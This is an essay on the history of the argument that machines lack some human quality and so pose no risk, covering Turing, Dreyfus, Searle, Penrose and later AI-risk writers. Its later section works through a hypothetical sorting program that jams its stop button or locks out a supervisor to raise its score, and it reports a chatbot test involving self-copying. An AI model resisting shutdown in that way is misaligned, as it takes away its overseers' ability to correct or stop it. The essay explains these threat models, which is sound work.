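# The human exceptionalism argument for dismissing AI risk

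## The argument and Turing's replies to it, 1949 to 1951

The human exceptionalism argument holds that machines lack some quality that only humans have, and so can neither match us nor endanger us. People use it to dismiss the risk from artificial intelligence (AI), which is the possibility that AI systems cause severe harm, including by acting against their makers' intentions. Defenders of the argument have named various qualities, including creativity, judgment, understanding and consciousness, which here means subjective experience.

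The modern debate took shape in Manchester in 1949, a year after engineers at the university first ran a computer that stored its own program. In June the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson gave a lecture, *The mind of mechanical man* (1949), arguing that such machines were not brains. His colleague, the mathematician Alan Turing, answered him and several other critics in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), and the two works contain much of what people now say on either side.

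### The form of the argument

Written out in steps, the argument looks like this:

1. Human beings have a quality, Q, that no machine will ever have.
2. Nothing that lacks Q can seriously rival or endanger human beings.
3. Therefore no machine can seriously rival or endanger human beings.

Anyone who accepts both premises has to accept the conclusion. The problem is that people use Q to stand for two quite different kinds of thing.

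When Q is an ability, such as composing music or planning a campaign, the speaker is making a capability claim, that machines will never be able to do some task that humans do. A machine that does the task refutes this claim. When Q is an inner state, such as understanding, feeling or consciousness, the speaker is making an inner-state claim, that a machine may do the task but will lack that state. No performance can refute this second claim, because the speaker already accepts that a machine might do the task perfectly.

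The harmlessness inference is the step from "machines lack this quality" to "machines are not dangerous." If machines could not plan, that would be a decent reason to think that none will ever outplan us, though many things that cannot plan, such as viruses, are still dangerous. If machines can plan but feel nothing while they do it, a defender of the argument needs a different reason to think they are harmless. A claim about machines' inner states is hard to refute, but by itself it gives little reason to feel safe. The defender needs a single quality, Q, that machines will certainly never have and whose absence would keep them harmless.

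Chess shows how easily a speaker can move from one of these claims to another. Turing wrote the rules of a chess program before any machine could run it. The rules scored features of a position, giving 0.2 points for each rank a pawn had advanced, for example, and 1.0 for a threat of mate. According to ChessBase's *Reconstructing Turing's "Paper Machine"*, he worked through them by hand, taking more than half an hour a move, and beat a beginner but lost to a colleague. A few years later, a chess columnist in The Spectator (1955) considered a machine that scored positions in much the same way and found very good moves. The columnist wrote that it would be doing the equivalent of what people normally regard as thought, and that if it also learned from its errors, Botvinnik, then the world champion, might have to worry. The columnist did not believe this was possible.

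That was a capability claim, and it was wrong. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a match in 1997. Someone might reply that the program plays well but has no idea that it is playing chess. That may be true, but it is an inner-state claim, and the columnist was still wrong. If the same person concludes that there is nothing to fear from such a machine, that is the harmlessness inference, and the reply does not support it, because Kasparov lost whether or not the program knew it was playing chess. A chess program is harmless because all it can do is choose moves on a board. Anyone who thinks it is harmless because it lacks understanding has reached a true conclusion for a bad reason, and may well apply that reason to machines that can do much more.

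The standard changed in this way in Manchester. Turing had used chess as his example of machine intelligence since at least 1946, according to *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (Gonçalves, 2024), a history of the dispute. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi was unimpressed. He accepted that a machine could play a routine game of chess, and could perform any other art to the extent that someone could specify its rules. Gonçalves thinks Polanyi's response is partly why Turing moved to conversation, where nobody could write down the rules for doing well.

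### Heads in the sand

Turing considered the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss, and he replaced it with the imitation game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players, one of them a machine, and has to work out which one is the machine. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of getting it right after five minutes. He then discussed nine objections to the idea that machines could think.

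Turing gave the name "heads in the sand" to the objection that it would be so terrible if machines could think that we had better trust they never will. He admitted that hardly anyone puts it so openly, but he thought it affected most people who considered the matter at all. He wrote that people like to believe humans are superior to the rest of creation, and preferably *necessarily* superior, since then there is "no danger" of humans losing their "commanding position". He expected the feeling to be strongest among intellectuals, because they value the power of thinking more than others do. He did not think the objection substantial enough to need refuting. Consolation would be more appropriate, he wrote, and perhaps people should seek it in the transmigration of souls.

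The word "necessarily" matters because humans could lose a lead that they merely happen to hold. A list of things machines cannot do yet therefore offers only brief comfort. People want a quality that machines *cannot* have, and Turing's diagnosis explains why they keep looking for one after each earlier candidate has failed.

Turing did not offer this point about motives as a refutation, and it does not work as one, because people can believe a true thing for comfort. His only evidence about motives was his own observation of colleagues, and psychologists did not run experiments on the question until much later. But someone who hopes that machines cannot think because the consequences would be dreadful has already agreed that thinking machines would be dangerous, and has no other reason for calm if it turns out that machines can think.

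### The sonnet and the oral examination

Jefferson had a much better argument. In the passage Turing quotes, Jefferson said he would not agree that a machine equals a brain until it could write a sonnet or compose a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt", and know that it had written it. He added that no mechanism could feel pleasure at its successes or grief when its valves fuse, or be charmed by sex. It could at most signal such feelings artificially, which he called "an easy contrivance".

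Jefferson demanded that a machine write a sonnet, which anybody can check, and that it do so *because of* something it felt, which nobody can verify by reading the poem. He had biological reasons for insisting on the second demand. Gonçalves describes Jefferson's view that hormones shape behaviour and that nerve impulses are chemical as well as electrical. Jefferson also made fun of the mechanical tortoises that the neurophysiologist Grey Walter had proposed, imagining that a real tortoise would find one "a puzzling companion and a disappointing mate".

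In 1960, Jefferson called the lecture "a protest against jumping to conclusions", aimed at people who identified the new machines with the brain more closely than he thought justified. He was not arguing that computers were safe, and his warning was reasonable for the computers of 1949.

Turing first responded in a remark to *The Times*, saying that the comparison was a little unfair because another machine would better appreciate a sonnet written by a machine. In his more serious reply, he argued that if the only way to be sure a machine thinks is to be the machine, then the only way to be sure a man thinks is to be that man. This is solipsism, the view that one can be certain only of one's own mind. In daily life, people instead follow what he called "the polite convention that everyone thinks", and he was sure that Jefferson did not want to give it up.

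Next he proposed an oral examination like those teachers use to check whether a pupil understands something or has only memorized it. In his example, the examiner asks the machine whether "a spring day" would work as well as "a summer's day" in its sonnet, and the machine replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine says nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day and that Mr Pickwick would not mind the comparison, the machine answers that the phrase means a typical winter's day. Turing doubted that Jefferson would still call the machine an easy contrivance if it could keep giving such answers.

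The reply about other minds succeeds against a critic who demands direct access to feelings, since that critic has no such access to a colleague's feelings either. But people also credit each other with minds because they have similar brains and bodies and grew up in similar ways, and a machine that talks well has none of these similarities. The philosopher Wolfe Mays, who had attended the Manchester seminars where Turing met his critics, made a similar point in *Can Machines Think?* (1952). He wrote that if a machine repeated "I feel toothache", we would not attach the significance to it that we would if a person said it, and we might suppose that there was a gramophone record inside.

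Turing had foreseen that a machine might only replay recorded answers, as a gramophone does. Follow-up questions are meant to expose such a machine, but they cannot catch every case. Gonçalves reports that John McCarthy and Claude Shannon, two founders of AI research, saw it as a weakness of the test that a machine might play the game by looking up its answers in a suitable "dictionary". Good answers are evidence of ability, but they don't show how the machine produced them.

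So Turing did not refute the claim about inner states. He wrote that there was a mystery about consciousness, but that nobody had to solve it to answer his question about the game. That is true, but his critics had asked something else. At the seminar of October 1949, the philosopher Dorothy Emmet remarked that "the vital difference seems to be that a machine is not conscious". According to the surviving notes, *The Mind and the Computing Machine*, Turing responded that a person adding up on a blackboard consciously follows a method while a neural mechanism works unconsciously underneath, and that one should keep the two apart. This does not answer Emmet, and neither does his 1950 paper. The paper also does not discuss whether a machine would have to feel anything before it could do harm, which is the question that matters for AI risk.

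### Things machines will never do

Another group of objections takes the form "you will never be able to make one to do X". Turing collected examples of X, including being kind, having a sense of humour, knowing right from wrong, making mistakes, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, learning from experience, using words properly and doing something really new. The list mixes abilities a machine could demonstrate, such as learning from experience and using words properly, with inner states, such as enjoying strawberries.

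Turing observed that people usually gave no support for these statements, and he suspected that they had drawn them from the machines they had seen. Those machines were ugly, each served one narrow purpose, and none varied much in its behaviour, so people concluded that all machines must be like that. Turing compared them to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. He thought many of the limits came from small storage, and storage was growing.

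Turing's reply defeats the claim that machines will never do something when that claim rests only on experience of past machines. It does not show that machines will do any particular thing on the list, and Turing admitted that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature". The reply also applies to anyone who argues that machines will do everything on the list because they have already done many of the things on it, since that too generalises from a limited sample. A defender of the "never" claim needs a reason of principle, based on what machines are and not just on what they have been like so far. One objection offered such a reason, using Kurt Gödel's theorem about the limits of formal systems.

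Turing called the criticisms on this list "often disguised forms of the argument from consciousness". He wrote that describing a method by which a machine could do one of the things listed does not make much of an impression, because people think the method, being mechanical, must be rather base. The same thing happens in the chess example, where the critic starts with a task, sees how a machine could do it, and then realizes that the objection was not about the task.

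The best-known item on the list, that a machine cannot do anything really new, goes back to Ada Lovelace. In 1842 she wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage planned but never finished, "has no pretensions to originate anything" and "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform". The physicist Douglas Hartree revived her words in 1949, though he left open whether later machines might learn. The objection still circulates. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* (2026) pairs Lovelace with the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who wrote in 1887 that every reasoning machine is "destitute of all originality".

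Turing replied that machines often took him by surprise. This reply is not strong, because he admitted that the surprises came from his own careless calculations, and a roll of the dice can surprise people without originating anything. He made a better point when he asked how people can be certain that their original work did not simply grow from a seed planted by teaching. Anyone who discounts a machine's novelty because it came from its program and training has to explain why human novelty, which comes from inheritance and education, should count for more.

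Turing's best answer was about learning. He wanted to build a simple "child machine" and educate it, partly with reward and punishment signals that would make it more or less likely to repeat what it had just done. He expected its teacher to often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". In a BBC talk the next year, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Turing (1951) discussed the wording of Lovelace's claim that the machine can do whatever we know how to order. Readers may take this to mean that it can do *only* what we know how to order, which Turing denied. A machine does only what we order it to do, but we can give an order without knowing where it will lead, just as we can plant a seed without understanding germination.

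This is a good reply, and engineers who train today's language models, neural networks that learn from text and usually from further feedback, are in much the same position as Turing's teacher. The reply is also uncomfortable, because a machine that can be original in the way Turing described might also do things that nobody intended. If it could do only what its makers knew how to order, they could foresee what it would do.

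### The warning of 1951

Opponents of Turing's research had expressed fear of the machines within days of Jefferson's lecture. Gonçalves found that a Catholic priest invoked *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's novel about a revolt of the machines, in a letter to *The Times* on 14 June 1949. An editorial in the *British Medical Journal* did the same on 25 June, in the issue that printed Jefferson's text. Both urged scientists to keep their distance from Turing's research. These early opponents did not believe that a mindless machine was nothing to worry about.

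In the BBC talk, broadcast on 15 May 1951, Turing said that a machine that can think might be more intelligent than its makers, "and then where should we be?" Even if people could keep control, perhaps by cutting the power when it mattered, they would feel humbled as a species. He said that pigs or rats might in theory supersede us too, but that nobody expects this for millions of years. He thought the danger from machines was much closer, "remote but not astronomically remote", and that if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next thousand years.

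Turing went further the same year in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk to a Manchester discussion programme. He pointed out that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other, so at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*. Gonçalves hears irony in Turing's use of Butler, and there probably is some. The argument is also very short, and Turing did not explain why the machines would want control or how they would get it. But the advantages he gave them were long life and the ability to learn from one another, and he did not mention feelings.

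Near the end of the BBC talk, Turing said that speakers customarily offered their audience "a grain of comfort" by claiming that no machine could ever imitate some particularly human characteristic, such as writing good English or smoking a pipe. "I cannot offer any such comfort," he said, "for I believe that no such bounds can be set."

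## Dreyfus, Searle and Penrose on what machines lack, 1961 to 1996

Turing had complained that people who listed things machines would never do usually gave no reasons. Over the next few decades, the philosophers Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle and the mathematician Roger Penrose gave reasons for thinking that machines lack something. Dreyfus and Penrose made claims about machines' capabilities, while Searle made a claim about their inner states and was willing to suppose that a machine could answer questions as well as any person.

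### Dreyfus and the limits of rules

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. Dreyfus, who taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), compared the predictions with the results in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965), a paper for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. He reported that the chess program Simon had helped to write had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. Research on machine translation had also stalled, after costing five government agencies about 16 million dollars.

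Dreyfus thought these failures had a common cause. The AI of the time was symbolic AI, which engineers built from explicit symbols and hand-written rules. People, he argued, handle information in three "uniquely human" ways that such programs leave out:

- **Fringe consciousness** is a background awareness that guides attention. A chess player notices that a rook is undefended without having checked every piece in turn. Dreyfus called this "zeroing in", and he contrasted it with "counting out", the step-by-step checking of moves that comes afterwards.
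- **Essence/accident discrimination** is the ability to tell what matters in a problem from what doesn't. Simon and his colleagues had a program that planned its way through logic problems, but they had themselves sorted its twelve operations into eight essential and four inessential ones before it started.
- **Ambiguity tolerance** is the ability to make a meaning only as precise as the situation requires. "Stand near me" means one thing to a child in a crowd and another to a physicist at a bomb test. Dreyfus borrowed a further example from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who claimed that no imaginable program could work out that "pen" means a playpen in "The box was in the pen."

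Dreyfus argued that digital computers could not acquire these abilities. A digital computer works on discrete, unambiguous pieces of information, and in everyday life nobody can list all the pieces that might matter. Someone betting on a horse usually looks at its age, jockey and past performance, but the race may depend on whether the horse is allergic to goldenrod or the jockey has just had a fight with the owner. A machine that checked every such possibility would never finish, and one that ignored them would sometimes do worse than an intelligent person. Adding a program to select the relevant facts would not help, because that program would also need a way to tell what was relevant, and so on without end.

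He sorted intelligent activity into four areas and made a forecast for each.

| Area | Examples | Forecast for digital computers |
|---|---|---|
| Associationistic: learned by repetition, with no need for meaning | Memory games, word-by-word translation | Programmable |
| Simple formal: exact rules and manageable calculation | Noughts and crosses, checkers, reading a typed page | Programmable |
| Complex formal: exact rules but too many possibilities to work through | Chess, go, proofs in the harder parts of mathematics | "amenable to only a small extent" |
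| Non-formal: dependent on context that nobody has spelled out | Natural language, riddles, open-ended problems, distorted patterns | "totally intractable" |

The best early reply came from Seymour Papert, a mathematician and AI researcher at MIT. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), he complained that Dreyfus would think of the most obvious method for a task, see that it failed, and conclude that no method could succeed. Dreyfus wrote, for example, as if a computer could find an item in a long list only by searching all of it. Dreyfus also drew conclusions about all digital computers from the "puny machines" of the first decade, without asking what a computer a million times larger might do.

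In 1967 Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play Mac Hack, a chess program by the MIT programmer Richard Greenblatt, and Dreyfus lost. He protested that he had never said computers could not play chess. This was fair, since he had written only that no existing program played even amateur chess, and had granted that a machine could in principle calculate the whole game. But he had also forecast that there would "always be games that people can win and machines cannot", because any shortcut that made the calculation manageable would discard some winning moves. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 largely by counting out, at around 200 million positions a second, with little of the zeroing in that human players do.

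Go has far more possible positions than chess, and counting out alone never produced a strong player. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. AlphaGo used neural networks, trained on games between people and then on games against itself, to pick out promising moves and judge positions, and it searched ahead from there. This closely resembles the zeroing in followed by counting out that Dreyfus had described. Good play at go does need something like zeroing in, as he argued, but digital computers can do more of it than he thought.

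Dreyfus said that digital computers lack ambiguity tolerance "by definition", and AlphaGo's neural networks were programs running on digital computers. The limit he stated therefore applies to them, though his defenders can answer that neural networks are a different sort of machine from the ones he attacked. He did leave room for "nondigital automata", and he quoted the engineer Claude Shannon's hope for a computer that would work with patterns and vague similarities.

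Turing had already identified the flaw in this kind of argument. He agreed that nobody could write rules of conduct for every eventuality, such as a traffic light that shows red and green together. But he distinguished these rules, which a person can consciously follow, from laws of behaviour, the laws of nature that apply to a person's body whether or not the person knows them. The lack of a complete set of rules doesn't show that there are no such laws. Similarly, a neural network follows exact arithmetic, although nobody has written it a rule for the word "pen".

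Dreyfus was still right about a lot. Simon's predictions did not come true by their deadlines, and hand-written rules never produced good general translation. Dreyfus also noted in his table that people learn non-formal activities from examples, and engineers later made their major advances with language by training networks on examples. Language models now interpret sentences like Bar-Hillel's without difficulty.

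If Dreyfus had been right about digital computers too, that would have been a good reason to worry less about AI. A machine that cannot cope with language or unexpected situations may cause accidents, but it is unlikely to outmanoeuvre people in the world at large. Dreyfus did not draw this conclusion when he summed up his case. He worried about wasted time and money, and recommended that people and computers work together. Papert thought readers took comfort from Dreyfus's paper anyway. He wrote that many people praised it because they liked its conclusions, and that it was "cowardice" to meet the steady advance of the computer with philosophers' assurances that it could go no further.

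### Searle's room

Papert also warned his readers about discussions that began with whether a mechanical chess champion was feasible and ended with whether it would have an "inner experience" like ours. Searle, by contrast, wrote about the machine's inner state from the start.

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He knows no Chinese, and the characters are "meaningless squiggles" to him. The rules tell him which characters to send out in response to those that come in, and he can follow the rules by looking only at the characters' shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside are asking questions in Chinese, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's even though he does not understand a word of the conversation.

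The argument runs as follows:

1. If running the right program were enough for understanding Chinese, then anyone who ran it would understand Chinese.
2. Searle runs the program in the room, and he does not understand Chinese.
3. Therefore running the right program is not enough for understanding Chinese.

Searle later put the point more generally, in what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* calls his "derivation from axioms". Programs are purely formal, meaning that they are rules for handling symbols. Minds have contents, because thoughts are about things. Rules for handling symbols are not enough by themselves to give the symbols meaning, so programs are not enough for minds. Searle's term for what programs lack is intentionality, the property that makes a mental state about something.

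The best-known objection, the systems reply, rejects the first premise. Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rules and the paper, and the whole system may understand Chinese even though he does not, just as a Chinese speaker understands Chinese although no single brain cell does. Searle answered that he could memorize the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, and he would still not understand Chinese. His critics can say that his head would then contain two sets of abilities, one for answering questions in Chinese and one limited to English. Searle found this absurd. It is odd, but so is a man memorizing such a rulebook, and intuitions about a case so far from ordinary life are weak evidence.

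The robot reply accepts that symbols alone are not enough and proposes to connect them to the world. If a computer controlled a robot with cameras and arms, its symbol for a hamburger could have some connection with hamburgers. Searle answered that adding something to the program concedes his main point. He also imagined himself inside the robot, receiving the camera's signals as more squiggles and sending out squiggles, some of which would move the arms. He would not know that the squiggles came from a camera or moved anything.

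In the brain-simulator reply, objectors imagine a program that copies the firing of every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain. They say that anyone who denies that the program understands Chinese must also deny that the speaker does. Searle responded by imagining a man working a system of water pipes and valves laid out like the connections in that brain, and he thought it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese. In his view, a simulation copies the pattern of the firings but not the brain's power to produce thoughts, just as a simulated storm makes nobody wet. But a simulated calculator does real arithmetic, and the disagreement is largely about whether simulated understanding would likewise be real.

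Even if Searle was right, the Chinese room still gives correct answers. The thought experiment depends on this, because nobody would be tempted to credit the room with understanding if its answers made no sense. Searle applied the argument to any simulation of human mental phenomena on a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, but the argument sets no limit on how well such a program can perform. In his version of the robot case, a man who understands nothing moves the robot's arms, and the robot could still injure someone.

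Searle also did not reserve minds for humans. He attributed intentionality to animals, and he held that the causal features of brains produce it, so an artificial machine with the same causal powers would have it too. In his 1980 paper, Searle wrote about minds and did not argue that programs are safe. He addressed their safety in 2014, when he reviewed a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

In 1990, Penrose reviewed *Mind Children*, a book by the roboticist Hans Moravec, for The New York Review of Books. He wrote that if Searle was right, a program could in principle control a robot just as a human could, and computers would eventually outperform people and take over without being conscious. Consciousness on this planet would then have "surrendered to being ruled by insentient robots". Penrose called this prospect dismal but did not expect it, because he thought Searle had conceded too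 much about what computers could do.

### Penrose and Gödel's theorem

Penrose's reason came from logic. A formal system is a set of axioms together with mechanical rules for deriving statements from them, and it is sound if everything it proves is true. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed how to construct, for any such system F that includes basic arithmetic, a sentence G(F) that amounts to "F does not prove this sentence". The philosopher J. R. Lucas used this result against the idea that minds are machines in 1961. In outline, the argument is:

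1. Suppose that a formal system F captures all the mathematics that humans can prove.
2. If F proved G(F), then G(F) would be false, and F would have proved a falsehood.
3. So if F is sound, F does not prove G(F). That is exactly what G(F) states, so G(F) is true.
4. We can see that F is sound, so we can see that G(F) is true.
5. We have therefore established a truth that F cannot prove, which contradicts the supposition.

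A computer running a fixed program can prove only what some formal system proves, so it would follow that no computer can match human mathematical insight.

In 1950 Turing had answered an earlier form of this argument, which he stated using his own theorem about machines. Any given machine will answer some questions wrongly or never answer them, such as "Will this machine ever answer 'Yes' to any question?" asked about a suitably chosen machine. Turing pointed out that people had asserted without proof that the human intellect has no such limits. He added that humans often give wrong answers too, and that anyone who catches a machine out has beaten only that machine, while other machines may be cleverer.

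Human error matters because Gödel's theorem puts no such limit on a system that contradicts itself. Penrose (1996), replying to critics of his book *Shadows of the Mind*, argued that mathematicians' mistakes are irrelevant because mathematicians can correct them by reference to an ideal standard of proof that they are able to perceive. He wrote that if that standard were unsound, all of science would come crashing down with it. This seems too strong, since scientists can rely on methods that work very well without a guarantee that they never fail.

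The philosopher David Chalmers was willing to grant that human reasoning is fundamentally sound, but he still found a gap at the fourth step. In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (1995), he observed that F can itself prove the statement "if F is consistent, then G(F) is true". Humans have an advantage only if they can also see that F is consistent, which may be hard because a system that captured human reasoning might be as complicated as a brain. Penrose had argued that we could check its axioms and rules one at a time. Chalmers replied that a simulated brain or a neural network does not come as a list of axioms and rules. Logicians can convert it into one, but the rules may then be as hard to check as the original.

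This leaves the possibility that mathematicians follow a sound procedure without being able to tell that it is sound. Penrose thought this very far-fetched, because a procedure for advanced mathematics would not have helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. He thought natural selection had favoured a general ability to understand instead. That is plausible, but a general ability might also be computational, and only the Gödel argument gives any reason to think otherwise.

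Penrose's second argument does not require anyone to inspect F. Suppose I am F, meaning that F captures every method of proof available to humans. My methods are sound, so F is sound, and so is F′, which is F with the statement "I am F" added. Then G(F′) is true and F′ cannot prove it. But I worked out that G(F′) is true by assuming that I am F, and F′ contains that assumption. I can therefore prove something that F′ cannot, so I am not F.

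Chalmers considered this a much better argument and admitted that he saw no immediate refutation. He eventually blamed the premise that we know beyond any doubt that we are sound. A reasoner that is certain of its own soundness contradicts itself when given a sentence that amounts to "I do not believe this sentence". It can see that believing the sentence would make it unsound, so it concludes that it does not believe it. If so, the sentence is true, and the reasoner believes it after all. This happens whether or not the reasoner is a computer, so Chalmers concluded that Penrose had blamed the wrong premise, and that we may be sound but cannot be completely certain of it.

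Penrose replied that the contradiction disappears if the reasoner makes claims only about whether particular computations run forever. He described an imaginary system that asserts every true statement of this kind and no false ones, and can trust itself without contradiction. But he said that this system is not a computer. The restriction does not help a computer, because "F will never prove a contradiction" is itself a statement that a computation runs forever, and Gödel showed that a consistent F cannot prove it. So Penrose has to assume that human mathematicians have a certainty about their own soundness that no computer could have, which is very close to what he was trying to prove.

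Even a successful Gödel argument would directly show only that no computer captures all of ideal human mathematics. It would not rule out computers that are good at chess, persuasion or breaking into other computers, or even ones that prove at least as many theorems as real mathematicians do.

Penrose expected much more, because he thought computers lack understanding in general. In his 1996 reply he wrote that sensitive enough questioning would usually expose a computer without understanding, and that he did not believe a computational robot could hold an "easy-flowing intelligent-sounding dialogue". In an interview with Patel (1995), in *The ascendancy of man*, he called it "simply wrong" to claim that neural networks trained for long enough would develop qualities that look like human understanding. These are claims about capability, and they look weak now that language models hold long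 conversations and prove new theorems.

Penrose attributed what computers lack to physical processes, not supernatural ones. He believed that no computer can simulate these processes, and he hoped that a future theory linking quantum mechanics to the everyday world would describe them. He thought they might occur in microtubules, tiny tubes inside living cells. He told Patel that anyone who knew how to harness this physics could in principle build a "non-human (maybe not even a biological) device that is genuinely intelligent". His claim, like those of Dreyfus and Searle, leaves open the possibility that some other kind of machine could have what computers lack.

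Of the three, Penrose came closest to the full human exceptionalism argument. In The New York Review of Books he wrote that if all thought is computation, computers will almost inevitably become "our masters", but that if our minds go beyond computation, "we may expect that computers will always remain subservient." He inferred harmlessness from a claim about capability, which is at least the right kind of reason. But in the same review he discussed Moravec's idea that computer viruses could mutate and evolve outside human control. Penrose was alarmed by Moravec's calm about this and found it almost inconceivable that anyone could trust such a process. Viruses understand nothing, so if they can escape control in this way, a lack of understanding does not keep computers subservient.

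In 1995 Penrose said that he had no objection to the idea of computers taking over the world but thought it incorrect. He later told Fink (2020), in *Roger Penrose's singular mind*, that he doubted machines would ever reach general intelligence, and that his big concern was "that people will believe machines actually understand things".

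## Whether a machine without consciousness can be dangerous, 2010 to 2026

Penrose expected computers to remain subservient because he thought their abilities would always be too limited. People who accept that machines could have these abilities, but not consciousness, need a different reason not to worry. Searle offered one in 2014, but Chalmers had already written about why a machine's inner life might not matter to the rest of us.

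Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, examined the idea that machines will design better machines, which will in turn design better ones. He described three steps: AI at least as intelligent as an average human, then soon afterwards AI more intelligent than any human, and soon after that superintelligence, which he defined as AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He allowed that the first step could take centuries, and that a disaster or a deliberate decision to stop could prevent any of the three.

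Chalmers defended the first step by arguing that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to emulate it. Penrose's objection did not affect the argument, which does not require the AI to be an ordinary computer. Chalmers thought Searle was wrong too, but he set that dispute aside by stipulating that "intelligence" would refer only to behaviour. He wrote that if systems produce superintelligent outputs, then whether or not they are conscious, "they will have a transformative impact on the rest of the world."

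This stipulation gives no reason to expect such systems to exist, but it means that anyone who objects only to calling them conscious has not disputed the forecast. A transformative impact could also be good, and Chalmers listed both cures for all known diseases and the end of the human race as possibilities. So a defender of the harmlessness inference can still argue that a machine without consciousness would never turn against us.

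### Searle's argument about malice

Searle argued this in *What Your Computer Can't Know* (2014), his review of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. He accepted that behaviour is enough for many purposes, and that nobody needs to care whether a computer that flies aeroplanes is conscious. He thought the fear of a superintelligence destroying us was different:

1. People fear a superintelligence with a malicious motivation.
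2. The motivation has to be real for the danger to be real.
3. Only a conscious being can have a real motivation.
4. Computers running programs are not conscious.
5. So superintelligent computers that rise up and kill us "all by themselves" are not a real danger.

The fourth step depends on John Searle's Chinese room argument. According to a response in The Hedgehog Review (2014), Searle still allowed that people might someday build an artificial brain that is really conscious, much as an artificial heart really pumps blood.

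In *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2014) replied that Searle was wrong because "the danger of artificial intelligence is in its behavior". Google had worked hard on the safety of its self-driving cars without needing to believe that a car might feel malice toward pedestrians. Hibbard also described a danger that involves no malice. A computer that acts to win people's approval might change the people, because that could be easier than doing what they approve of.

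Bostrom had not claimed that a superintelligent machine would be malicious. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI risk, pointed out in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) that his definition of superintelligence was "noncommittal regarding qualia", meaning that it did not specify whether the machine would have subjective experience. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had made much the same assumption as Searle when he told people to relax because nobody could yet build a machine capable of intending evil.

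Searle could make a better argument. He found it easy to imagine robots that "a conscious mind" had programmed to kill every human in sight. Those robots would be lethal without any motives of their own because a person had directed them to kill. Searle could say that nobody directs a machine left to itself, so there is no reason it would end up harming us.

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?*, answered with an example from chess. Engineers tune a modern chess program by having it play many fast games against versions of itself and keeping the settings that win. The program may come to value positions with both rooks on the same file, and start moving its rooks there, although no programmer told it to. If Searle objects that the program has no real desire to move its rooks, Häggström is willing to call it a "z-desire", with a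 *z* for zombie, because the program moves them either way. A superintelligent program could likewise develop a z-desire to remove people who were in its way, and its lack of a real desire would not make those people any safer.

The chess example shows that a program can acquire a tendency that nobody programmed into it. But moving rooks is harmless, so Häggström still needs a reason to think that a machine with a harmless objective would acquire a harmful tendency.

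### How a harmless objective can lead to harm

The computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote, in a passage quoted by MIRI, that a sufficiently capable system will prefer to keep itself running and to acquire resources, "not for their own sake, but to succeed in its assigned task". Steve Omohundro, also a computer scientist, had made a longer version of this argument in a 2008 paper on what he called "basic AI drives".

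A small example shows how this works. Imagine a program that operates a parcel-sorting machine for an eight-hour shift. Its objective is the number of parcels sorted, and it always chooses the action with the highest expected number. The machine sorts 100 parcels an hour. From past shifts, the program estimates a 20 per cent chance that a supervisor will press the stop button halfway through. It could also spend the first half-hour jamming the button. The expected results are:

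- **Leave the button alone:** 0.8 × 800 + 0.2 × 400 = 720 parcels.
- **Jam the button first:** 7.5 × 100 = 750 parcels.

So the program jams the button, without any fear of being switched off or grudge against the supervisor. Jamming it reduces the program's total by 50 parcels and a stop reduces it by 400, so the program will jam the button whenever it estimates the chance of a stop at above 12.5 per cent. At 10 per cent it would leave the button alone, and its expected total would be 760 parcels.

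People can get hurt in the same way. Suppose the belt sorts more parcels at full speed but sometimes crushes a worker's hand. Injuries are not part of the objective, so unless they slow down the sorting, the program runs the belt at full speed. Russell made the general point that when an objective depends on only some of the things a system can affect, the system will often push the others to extremes, and people may care a great deal about those.

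An engineer could fix the first problem by subtracting 100 parcels from the program's score whenever it jams the button. The program would then leave the button alone, but it might lock the supervisor out of the room instead if nobody had thought to penalise that.

The example only works if the program can predict that someone might stop it, has some means of preventing this, and pursues its score single-mindedly. A chess program does not meet the first two conditions, so people don't worry that it will resist being unplugged. Language models do not contain an explicit objective like the parcel count. Their training makes behaviour that scored well more likely, and it is an open question how closely the result resembles a program that maximises a score.

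Advocates of the argument sometimes weaken it with careless language. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton described a test of a chatbot to an audience and concluded, "They want to survive like we do." But the test had instructed the chatbot to pursue a goal at all costs and had spelled out how it might copy itself to another server, so the result is poor evidence of a survival instinct. When the magazine's writer asked whether the chatbot had one, Hinton instead gave Omohundro's argument that an intelligent enough agent would work out that it has to survive to achieve the goals people gave it. This answer is much better, and it doesn't require the chatbot to want anything the way we do.

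### Vallor's objection to "superhuman"

Someone can believe that machines lack everything important about human minds and still consider them dangerous. Searle reviewed Luciano Floridi's book alongside Bostrom's, and Floridi replied that digital systems cannot think and are "no cleverer than a toaster". He thought the pressing problem was what our surroundings increasingly enable these systems to do.

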